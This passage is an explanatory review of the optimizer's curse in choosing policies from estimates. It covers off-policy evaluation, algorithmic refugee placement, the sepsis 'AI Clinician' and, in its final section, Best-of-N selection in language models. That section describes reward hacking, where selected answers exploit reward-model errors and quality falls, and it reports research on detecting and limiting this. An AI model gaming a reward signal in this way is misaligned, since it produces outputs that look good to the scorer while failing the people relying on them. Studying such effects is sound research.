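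Nobody knows the best b in advance, so the full method averages the gambler's wealth over all values of b. For their experiments, Ryu and colleagues used a simpler version that divides the wealth from the best b in hindsight by √(3.14(n + 1)), where n is the number of records.

In the clinic from the first example, this version gives a lower bound of 0.578 for the new policy and 0.600 for existing practice, so the clinic would keep existing practice. The usual margin for normal errors at the same 5 per cent level is 1.64 standard errors. Subtracting that instead would give bounds of 0.668 and 0.633, so the clinic would choose the new policy, which is in fact better. The betting bound doesn't assume normal errors, but its margin is wider here.

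Ryu and colleagues turned three classification datasets into logged decisions. A good classifier made 90 per cent of the recorded choices, and the rest were random. Six learning methods with eight settings each produced 48 candidate policies. The table shows the average percentage, over 50 repetitions, by which the chosen policy reduced estimated cost compared with a policy trained by plain importance weighting.

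| Dataset and share of data used | Logarithmic smoothing | Empirical Bernstein bound | Betting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits, 1% | 34.9 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| PenDigits, all | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| SatImage, 1% | 30.9 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| SatImage, all | 17.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| JPVowel, 1% | 40.6 | 44.6 | 44.5 |
| JPVowel, all | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The betting bound was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in every case. All three selection rules are pessimistic, so the test shows which cautious estimate works best, but not whether caution beats picking the highest estimate among the 48. The costs were also importance-weighted estimates, not exact values.

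### Scoring a policy on the data that produced it

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured the optimizer's curse for a common kind of decision, in which an organisation can afford to treat a fixed share of people and its policy treats those with the highest predicted benefit. In eight settings with known true effects, Li learned a policy and evaluated it on the same data with the doubly robust estimator. The estimates were too high by 6 to 39 per cent of the policy's value.

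Analysts often try to prevent this by cross-fitting the outcome model, which means predicting each person's outcome with a model fitted to other people. In Li's tests, the policy was still learned from all the data, and cross-fitting made the error 16 to 36 per cent larger. Suppose a treated person's expected outcome is 5 but the recorded outcome was 7 by luck, and the record has a weight of 2. A model fitted to data that include this record might predict 6, so the person contributes 6 + 2 × (7 − 6) = 8 to the estimate. A model fitted only to other people predicts 5, so the contribution is 5 + 2 × (7 − 5) = 9. These errors don't cancel, because a learned policy tends to select people whose outcomes were lucky.

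Honest evaluation cross-fits the policy, so it never uses the same person's outcome both to choose a policy and to score it. This reduced the average size of the error by 58 to 92 per cent. The result estimates how well the learning procedure works, not the value of the one policy learned from all the data, but the difference was small in the two settings where Li checked it. Measured against that policy's true value, the average error fell from 0.181 to 0.017 in one setting and from 0.237 to −0.019 in the other.

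Seven of the eight settings use the same people's characteristics with different simulated outcomes, so the evidence is narrower than the number of settings suggests. Li also found no overestimation in three datasets from randomised trials, all with yes-or-no outcomes. The curse mattered only where the model could easily fit noise in the outcomes.

Li then tested selection among fixed candidates. With three candidates and one shared log, collected by a policy resembling one of them, model-based evaluation found the best candidate 68 per cent of the time and importance weighting 57 per cent. With about seven candidates, these rates fell to 34 and 32 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for a random choice. Model-based evaluation had slightly higher regret than importance weighting here, because its wrong choices were worse. Importance weighting also chose the easiest candidate to evaluate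 too often, up to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was truly the best.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reference values were obtained. Model-based evaluation did better where Li knew the exact values, but importance weighting did better on the randomised trials. The reference values for the trials were importance-weighted estimates from the same people, so they shared chance errors with the importance-weighted estimates being tested. When Li measured accuracy against reference values from separate people, model-based evaluation was the most accurate on all three trials.

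### Choosing the evaluator

An analyst who uses fitted Q-evaluation to choose a policy must first choose its hyperparameters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. They made 15 versions of a simulated one-legged hopper by changing gravity and 15 more by changing the amount of noise, and treated selected versions as the real world. Each method was used to pick the version that best predicted a given policy's value from 3,200 recorded steps, and they averaged the errors over the policies tested.

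An obvious method is to pick the Q-function with the smallest mean squared violation of the Bellman equation on the records, but random transitions can make the true Q-function look worse than a wrong one. Suppose a state brings no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, so it is worth 1. The true Q-function is right on average at the first state but off by 1 on every record, so its mean squared violation there is 1. At the two later states it is 0. A wrong Q-function with values of 1.1, 0.6 and 1.6 for the three states has a mean squared violation of only 0.25 at the first state and 0.26 at the later two.

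LSTD-Tournament, the method Liu and colleagues propose, averages the violations without squaring them, so chance errors cancel. Before averaging, it multiplies the violations by each candidate's Q-values in turn, which stops opposite errors in different states from canceling each other. It then picks the candidate whose largest average, ignoring the sign, is smallest. It performed well throughout the hopper tests, while methods that sometimes beat it made very large errors in other versions of the simulator.

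Selection was hardest when the candidate simulators differed moderately. Very similar simulators give similar predictions, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference, and very different ones are easy to tell apart. These tests measure the accuracy of the value estimate, but an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee low regret when the analyst uses the evaluator to choose a policy. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) extends this kind of test to between 15 and 60 Q-functions fitted to data, and also scores errors in value.

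### Gains that a later test can confirm

Organisations often want a new policy to be tested on held-out data before it replaces an existing one. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore account for this test when choosing a policy. Their method finds the policies with the best trade-offs between expected gain and expected z-score, where the z-score is the estimated gain divided by its standard error.

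Suppose two people each score +1 on average with a treatment and −1 without it, and in the records a coin toss decided whether each was treated. The standard deviation of the outcome is 1 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Treating both yields the largest gain over the coin toss, 1.0 per person, with an expected z-score of 1.99. The policy with the highest z-score always treats the second person but gives the first a 50.5 per cent chance of treatment. It gains only 0.505 per person, but its z-score is 10.05 because the first person's chance of treatment stays so close to the coin toss's 50 per cent that their noisy outcome adds little error to the comparison.

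Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a randomised trial of 22 text messages encouraging about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccination. They fitted a model to 474,667 patients and evaluated policies by importance weighting on another 203,429. The model predicted that vaccinations would increase by 20 per cent if each patient received the message with the highest predicted effect. On the held-out patients, the estimated increase from this policy was 3.5 per cent and not statistically significant. The method's policy had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95 per cent level. It sent just over half the patients a message chosen partly at random, which kept it closer to the trial's assignments.

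The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Bastani and colleagues appear to have chosen this policy after seeing how a range of policies performed on the held-out patients. In their simulations of refugee placement, the model predicted very large gains even when the effect of placement did not vary from person to person, but no policy from the new method passed the held-out test. When the effect varied slightly, the new method found gains significant at the 99 per cent level, while the policy with the highest predicted value failed the test. The model's forecasts for the new method's policies were still much too high, so the held-out estimate was still needed.

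### Hidden causes and changing conditions

The simulators in these tests generate the records and the true values from the same fixed process, and the recorded choices depend only on information the analyst can also see. Real records may violate both conditions. If the clinic's doctors reserved drug B for patients who looked sturdy and did not record this, both halves of a split dataset would overstate how well B works, so honest evaluation would repeat the error. With enough records, even the lower bound for B would exceed its true value. Low regret in a simulator does not show how well a rule would choose from such records.

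The researchers in the flu study assigned messages at random, so hidden causes don't bias its results, but the study covers only one season and can't show whether the same messages would work the following year. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing changed conditions when they removed the true simulator from the list of candidates. The errors of all the selection methods grew as the remaining candidates became less like the true simulator.

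Several tests also guarantee more support than real records may have. Li gave every action a probability of at least 2 per cent, which limits the weights to 50, and Ryu and colleagues' behaviour policy chose actions at random a tenth of the time. An analyst whose records never contain a candidate's actions can't rely on either result.

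## Records of real decisions: refugee placement and sepsis treatment

Real records do not contain the true value of a new policy, so researchers have to estimate it, and most use a model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin surveyed the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. They looked for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and presented the estimated improvement as a main result. A keyword search found 875 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111, and the researchers reviewed the full texts of those and kept 55.

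Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of these evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. Twenty-five papers defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability, but a model that is stable and accurate on average can still overestimate the value of the policy chosen with it. Four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data, which doesn't help if both models share a bias. Nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, but none of the intervals accounted for the search that produced the policy. Only three papers chose their policy pessimistically, by looking for the one that did best under the worst model parameters near the estimates.

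The survey shows how common the method is, but it doesn't measure how often the method misleads. It covers one journal and selects papers that highlight a gain, and Bastani and colleagues did not re-estimate those gains.

### False gains in a simulated world

Bastani and colleagues chose refugee placement as their test case because several countries have already used algorithms to place refugees. In 2018 a team led by Kirk Bansak published a method in *Science* that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each possible location. A program then searches for the placements that maximize total predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity. Ahani and colleagues described a similar system for an American resettlement agency in 2021. The two studies reported employment gains of 22 to 75 per cent. Both calculated these gains by comparing the model's predictions for the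 new placements with the employment recorded under the old ones.

Bastani and colleagues tested what gain this procedure estimates when no gain is possible, by simulating refugees and 43 locations using the published American statistics. A simulated refugee's chance of employment is the average of the person's score and the location's score, so when every location is full, all placement rules give the same expected number employed. For example, suppose two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Sending the first refugee to the better location gives chances of 0.55 and 0.15, and swapping the two gives 0.35 and 0.35. The expected number employed is 0.70 either way.

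The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then optimised the placement of 1,000 others, repeating the placement step 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the estimated gains were around 60 per cent. A penalised regression and a random forest produced smaller false gains, though they could do worse than the trees under other simulation settings.

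Ahani's team had checked their result by refitting the model to resampled versions of the training data. In the simulation, this check removed most of the false gain for the random forest, part of it for the trees and none for the penalised regression. Importance weighting was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful with 43 locations and 1,000 refugees.

The simulation shows that the method can estimate a gain of 60 per cent when the true gain is zero, so a similar figure from real records is weak evidence by itself. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not prove the real placement rules ineffective, and the false gain could be a different size in the real records. For the United States, the 2018 model predicted a gain of about 13 percentage points over a baseline of 33.7 per cent employed. If that prediction were too high by 60 per cent of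 the baseline, or about 20 points, the optimised placements would have reduced employment.

### The reply from real records

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated the 2018 placements with importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator. They used the original American records, predictions and placements. According to the agency's staff and the researchers' checks, the agency's placements were unrelated to refugees' expected employment. The researchers could therefore use the share of refugees sent to each location as the placement probability.

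Some locations had received fewer than 1 per cent of refugees, so each person whose actual and proposed placements matched there counted more than a hundred times. In some runs, Bansak and colleagues pooled these locations into one, and anyone assigned to the pool would go to one of its locations at random. They also analysed a second data set, covering all of 2016, with a different type of model. In that analysis, the program placed refugees either all at once or, as an agency would have to, case by case as they arrived. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

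| Records and placement | Model-based | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication (33.7% employed) | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Replication, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 (34.2% employed), all at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016, all at once, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
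| 2016, on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| 2016, on arrival, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

If the model had greatly inflated the gains, the other two estimates would tend to be lower than the model's. They are higher in eight of the table's twelve comparisons, which is evidence against a large inflation. But the intervals are wide. In the replication without pooling, the doubly robust interval includes both no gain and a gain of 23 points, so it is consistent with both an accurate forecast and an entirely false one.

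Pooling gives clearer results. Bansak and colleagues also tried a variant of the doubly robust estimator and repeated some runs with placement probabilities estimated from refugees' characteristics. With these included, 11 of the 12 pooled estimates that correct the model or don't use it are significantly above zero. Yet the lower end of the pooled interval in the replication is 1.4 points. If that were the true gain, about nine tenths of the 12.5 points the model estimates would be error.

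The runs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because they reuse many of the same people and the two data sets overlap in time. The interval formula treats each person's placement as a separate random draw, but the agency placed families together, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The doubly robust estimates are higher for placement on arrival than for placement all at once. This difference is probably due to chance, since a program that knows about every arrival in advance should be able to do at least as well as one that doesn't.

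Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation protected their model from the optimizer's curse. Their trees keep predictions close to the average, so a model may correctly identify the better place for a refugee but understate the benefit. In Bastani and colleagues' ridge-regression example, however, regularisation created a difference between two places where none existed. A model's accuracy on past placements does not show which of these effects is present.

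### A randomised trial in Switzerland

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, tested the method on about 2,000 refugee cases, each a single person or a family, that the Swiss migration authority placed between January 2020 and June 2023. Placement officers saw the algorithm's recommended canton for a random half of the cases, and a canton drawn at random from the available places for the rest. They didn't know which kind of recommendation they were seeing, and they followed about 97 per cent of each. The two groups had identical quotas for each canton and group of origin, so the algorithm could not improve its results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

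In the comparison group, adults worked in 22.3 per cent of the months during their first three years. The algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 10 per cent. The gain was 3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7) for cases placed in 2022 and 2023, but there was no detectable gain for those placed in 2020 or 2021.

Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic. In the first two years, placing refugees in the cantons that the model ranked highest did not lead to better employment than placing them in cantons it ranked somewhat lower, probably because the model had learned from the economy before the pandemic. This explanation is plausible, but they had not specified the comparison in advance, and the evidence for a difference between the two periods is moderate (p = 0.039, or 0.070 without adjustment for refugees' characteristics).

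The trial makes it unlikely that placement is as ineffective in Switzerland as it is in the simulated world, but the gains were smaller than forecast. The forecast in the 2018 study was that employment among refugees in Switzerland at the end of the third year would rise from 15 to 26 per cent, a gain of 11 points or 73 per cent. The closest measure in the trial is employment in the 36th month, which was 44.8 per cent in the comparison group and 4.6 points higher with the algorithm (interval 0.8 to 8.5).

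The shortfall doesn't measure the optimizer's curse directly, because the 2018 forecast was for a different policy, which had no quotas by origin, placed a whole year's arrivals at once and used more information about each refugee. A fairer comparison uses the model's predictions for the placements that the authority actually made. For 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial found 3.9, so there is no sign that the prediction was inflated. For 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial did not detect one.

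The team that developed the method also ran the trial, although blinding and official employment records limited the scope for bias. The algorithm maximised predicted employment without subtracting anything for uncertainty. It chose among cantons that had all received refugees before, so the trial did not test a policy that recommends untried options.

### How the AI Clinician chose its policy

Sepsis treatment is harder to evaluate than refugee placement, because doctors make a series of decisions for each patient and their reasons may not be in the records. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement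 learning to derive a dosing policy from hospital records.

They developed the system with 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 units across the United States. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and combined five dose levels of each of the two treatments into 25 actions. Survival brought a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

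The method was pessimistic in two ways. First, the researchers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so the policy chose among treatments that doctors had given fairly often. Second, they compared 500 candidate policies and picked the one with the highest 95 per cent lower bound on its estimated value. Each candidate came from a model built on a random 80 per cent of the Boston records and was evaluated on the remaining 20 per cent by importance weighting, with the weights rescaled by their average.

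A 95 per cent bound meant for a single policy is too weak when there are 500 candidates. The standard formula sets the margin at 2.4 standard errors for one policy and 4.3 for 500. Komorowski and colleagues emphasised that once they had built enough models, the best policy's lower bound exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy, but the highest lower bound cannot fall as more models are added.

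Testing the chosen policy on other hospitals' records avoids this selection effect. In that test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy, a suspiciously large difference. Discounting reduces the value of survival from 100 to roughly 87 for a stay of about 14 steps, the average in the Boston data. On this scale, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent in the hospitals' records. The AI policy's 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2 per cent of patients died.

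More likely, a few survivors dominated the estimate. For the evaluation, the researchers assumed that the AI policy takes its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 per cent of the time. If those 24 are equally likely, one treatment decision that differs from the recommendation cuts a patient's weight in the estimate by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

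As in the coin-tossing clinic, patients whose treatment matches the recommendation at every step quickly become rare. If doctors had followed the recommendation half the time, independently at each step, only about five of the 79,073 patients would have received the recommended treatment at all 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues calculated their bounds by resampling the records, but resampling cannot show what would have happened to kinds of patients missing from such a small group.

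### Criticisms and replies

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reports another implausible result, that a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models. The paper attributes this to importance weighting, which mainly counts patients whose doctors did what the evaluated policy would have done. When a patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts fully against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

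Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the score of the no-drug policy came from the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them (30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent in the test records). This shows that the AI policy differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the patients who dominated the AI policy's estimate were as ill as the others.

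In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also checked the model by simulating patients under the doctors' own policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. This is good evidence that the model describes the treatment patients received, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for the treatments the AI policy would substitute.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, so the summary of that step may show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor. The system could then learn to give the drug to patients whose blood pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the steps were coarse but defended them as a compromise given the available data.

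Other objections were weaker. Jeter's team built its own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this version used different patients and a different model, so its behaviour was not evidence about the original. Jeter and colleagues had also calculated that 83.5 per cent of patients in the test database had sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues put the figure at about 10.4 per cent after adding patients whom the calculation had left out.

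Komorowski and colleagues defended the policy's safety by showing that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less, so many recommendations still had little support in the records even after rare transitions were excluded.

The 2018 study also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommendations. Doctors may depart furthest from usual doses when a patient is unusually ill, so this pattern could appear even if the recommended doses had no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, cautions that such systems assume the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. It recommends treating most of their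 results as hypotheses to test.

### Tests with doctors

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. The first study after that, described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, was a passive evaluation in which researchers showed intensive-care patients' data to off-duty doctors, so the system could not affect anyone's treatment. The next study would run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units, according to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*.

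The outcomes in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* include whether doctors think a suggested dose is appropriate, whether they change their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) also studied doctors' responses, in 24 patient scenarios. As of late 2026, no trial appears to have reported whether the AI Clinician improves survival. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026), a review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

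Doctors' agreement can help to identify dangerous recommendations, but it is a poor way to recognise better ones, because a dose that improves on current practice may look as wrong to a doctor as a harmful dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) discusses this problem in its experiment, which gave doctors safe and unsafe advice in a physical simulation of intensive care. The researchers designed the unsafe advice so that most clinicians would consider it inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked it. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high or low doses could still be right for some patients.

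## Experiments on language models that pick the best of many answers

Selection is easier to study in language models than in a clinic, because a program can generate thousands of answers to one question and researchers already know the right answer to many test questions. The simplest way to use the extra answers is Best-of-N, in which a language model samples N answers, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. A reward model is a second network, usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred.

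The answers are the options and the scores are estimates of their value, so the highest score tends to be too high, and more so as N grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse. It only loosely matches choosing policies from logged data, because the estimates concern single answers and anyone with enough computing power can add more options. A reward model also gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, much as the straight line in the treatment example always overrated full strength, so its errors are not chance errors that fresh data would change. The human comparisons correspond to the logged data, and an answer has little support if it is unlike the answers people compared.

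### Why quality can rise and then fall

Ordinary noise in the reward model would inflate the chosen answers' scores without making the answers worse. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality, by the same shrinkage formula that corrects the optimizer's curse. The best-scoring of 10 answers has an average quality of 1.09, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has an average quality of 2.29. Their average scores are twice those values.

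Quality falls when a few answers have badly wrong scores. Suppose the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining answer in 1,000 is worthless but has some feature that earns it the top score of 1.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
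| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Drawing more samples mainly yields better ordinary answers up to about 31 samples, after which it mainly raises the chance of including a worthless one. Researchers call the resulting decline in answer quality reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

An early systematic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they picked answers with a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

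$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model usually writes. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with N up to 60,000. The β term, which produces the fall, was smaller for larger reward models.

They attribute most of the fall to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. They did not test this interpretation separately, but they do show that normal noise alone could not have produced the fall.

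Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the selection method, average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because quality can rise throughout, the theorem doesn't show that a fall is inevitable, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Their method for finding the best N needs some answers whose true quality is known.

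More human judgments raise the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score that Best-of-N reached grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity is only 40 per cent larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when added noise reversed a third of the preferences.

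### When Best-of-N is the best method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how good the chosen answer can be when the reward model is imperfect. The reward model's error, ε, is the square root of its mean squared error on answers the language model typically writes. In the example with worthless answers, ε² is 0.001.

Coverage here describes how readily the language model produces the answers a better policy would give. It is measured by C, the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the language model, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the language model is right 5 per cent of the time and the better policy picks evenly among the model's correct answers, C is 20.

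Up to constants, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret of Best-of-N is at most

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that for any large N there are problems where the regret is about as large as the second term, so a tighter analysis could not remove that term.

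They also prove that for any method there are problems on which its regret is at least √(Cε²)/4. Best-of-N can come close to this limit if N is well chosen and the largest of the probability ratios is small, not just their average. The largest ratio can be much greater than the average. Suppose the better policy gives one answer 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, while the language model gives them 50 per cent and 0.001 per cent of the time. The average ratio is about 12, but the largest is 1,000.

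When only the reward model's average error, ε, is small, Best-of-N can fall short of the best possible guarantee whatever the value of N. Its worst-case regret then shrinks no faster than ε^(2/3). Making ε 1,000 times smaller would make the best possible bound on regret 1,000 times smaller, but the bound for Best-of-N only 100 times smaller.

### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a method that limits how much more often the program can return an answer than the language model would write it. It aims for the distribution of answers with the highest average score minus a penalty of β times a measure of distance from the language model's own distribution. The average error in the scores can be large only if this distance is large, so the penalised score acts as a cautious estimate for the whole distribution.

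The program first samples N answers and uses their scores to calculate a threshold, which is lower when β is larger. It then goes through a set of sampled answers one at a time. It rejects any answer that scores below the threshold and accepts any other with probability

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{threshold}}{\text{highest possible score}-\text{threshold}}.$$

The program returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further sample.

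In the example with worthless answers, β = 0.02 gives a threshold of about 0.8. The program accepts an answer with a score of 0.9 half the time and an answer with a score of 1 every time, and it needs about ten draws on average. It still accepts any worthless answer it draws, but it usually stops before drawing one, so it returns a worthless answer only about 1 per cent of the time. Average quality is 0.92. Allowing 5,000 draws instead of 100 hardly changes these results, because the program stops at the first acceptance. With the best setting, β = 0.003, average quality is 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 that Best-of-N reaches with 31 samples.

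Huang and colleagues prove that a well-chosen β keeps the regret within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes, although actual quality can fall towards the guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which a user rarely knows.

The experiments tested the method on school arithmetic (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples.

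| Reward model | GSM8K: Best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: Best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: Best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They suspect that the differences are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong. If the best policy picks evenly among the correct answers, the average and largest probability ratios are equal, and a well-tuned Best-of-N is then already close to optimal.

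### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, the caution method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) is meant to identify which high scores are wrong. It lowers the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar.

The method adapts a technique that reinforcement learning programs use to find new situations to explore. Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer after the first ten layers. They train it on ordinary answers that the language model wrote to practice questions, and nobody has to judge these answers. The second network predicts well for answers like those in its training data and badly for others, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward score and returns the answer with the highest result.

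Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
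|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised peak accuracy by about 3 points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily with N, but in the table it drops 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two tests, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward score, so the reward score was making the choice worse. These results come from a weak reward model, OASST, which also did badly in Huang and colleagues' tests, so they don't show how much caution would add to a better one.

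Accuracy depended on what the second network predicted. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9 per cent. A more elaborate second network predicted the representations more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, probably because it also predicted the representations of unfamiliar answers well.

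The penalty is not strictly a lower confidence bound, because nothing guarantees that the prediction error is at least as large as the reward model's error. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. The questions required the final number in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that selection by familiarity filters out answers that don't follow it. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

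### Unusual correct answers

Both methods can discard a correct answer because it is unusual. With β = 0.02 in the earlier example, InferenceTimePessimism returns any given answer at most about ten times as often as the language model writes it. An excellent answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts is therefore returned at most about once in 100, even if the reward model scores it correctly. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples would almost certainly return it if nothing else scored higher. Yu and colleagues similarly call Huang's method overly conservative because it penalises all departures from the language model's usual answers alike, even when the reward model scores them correctly.

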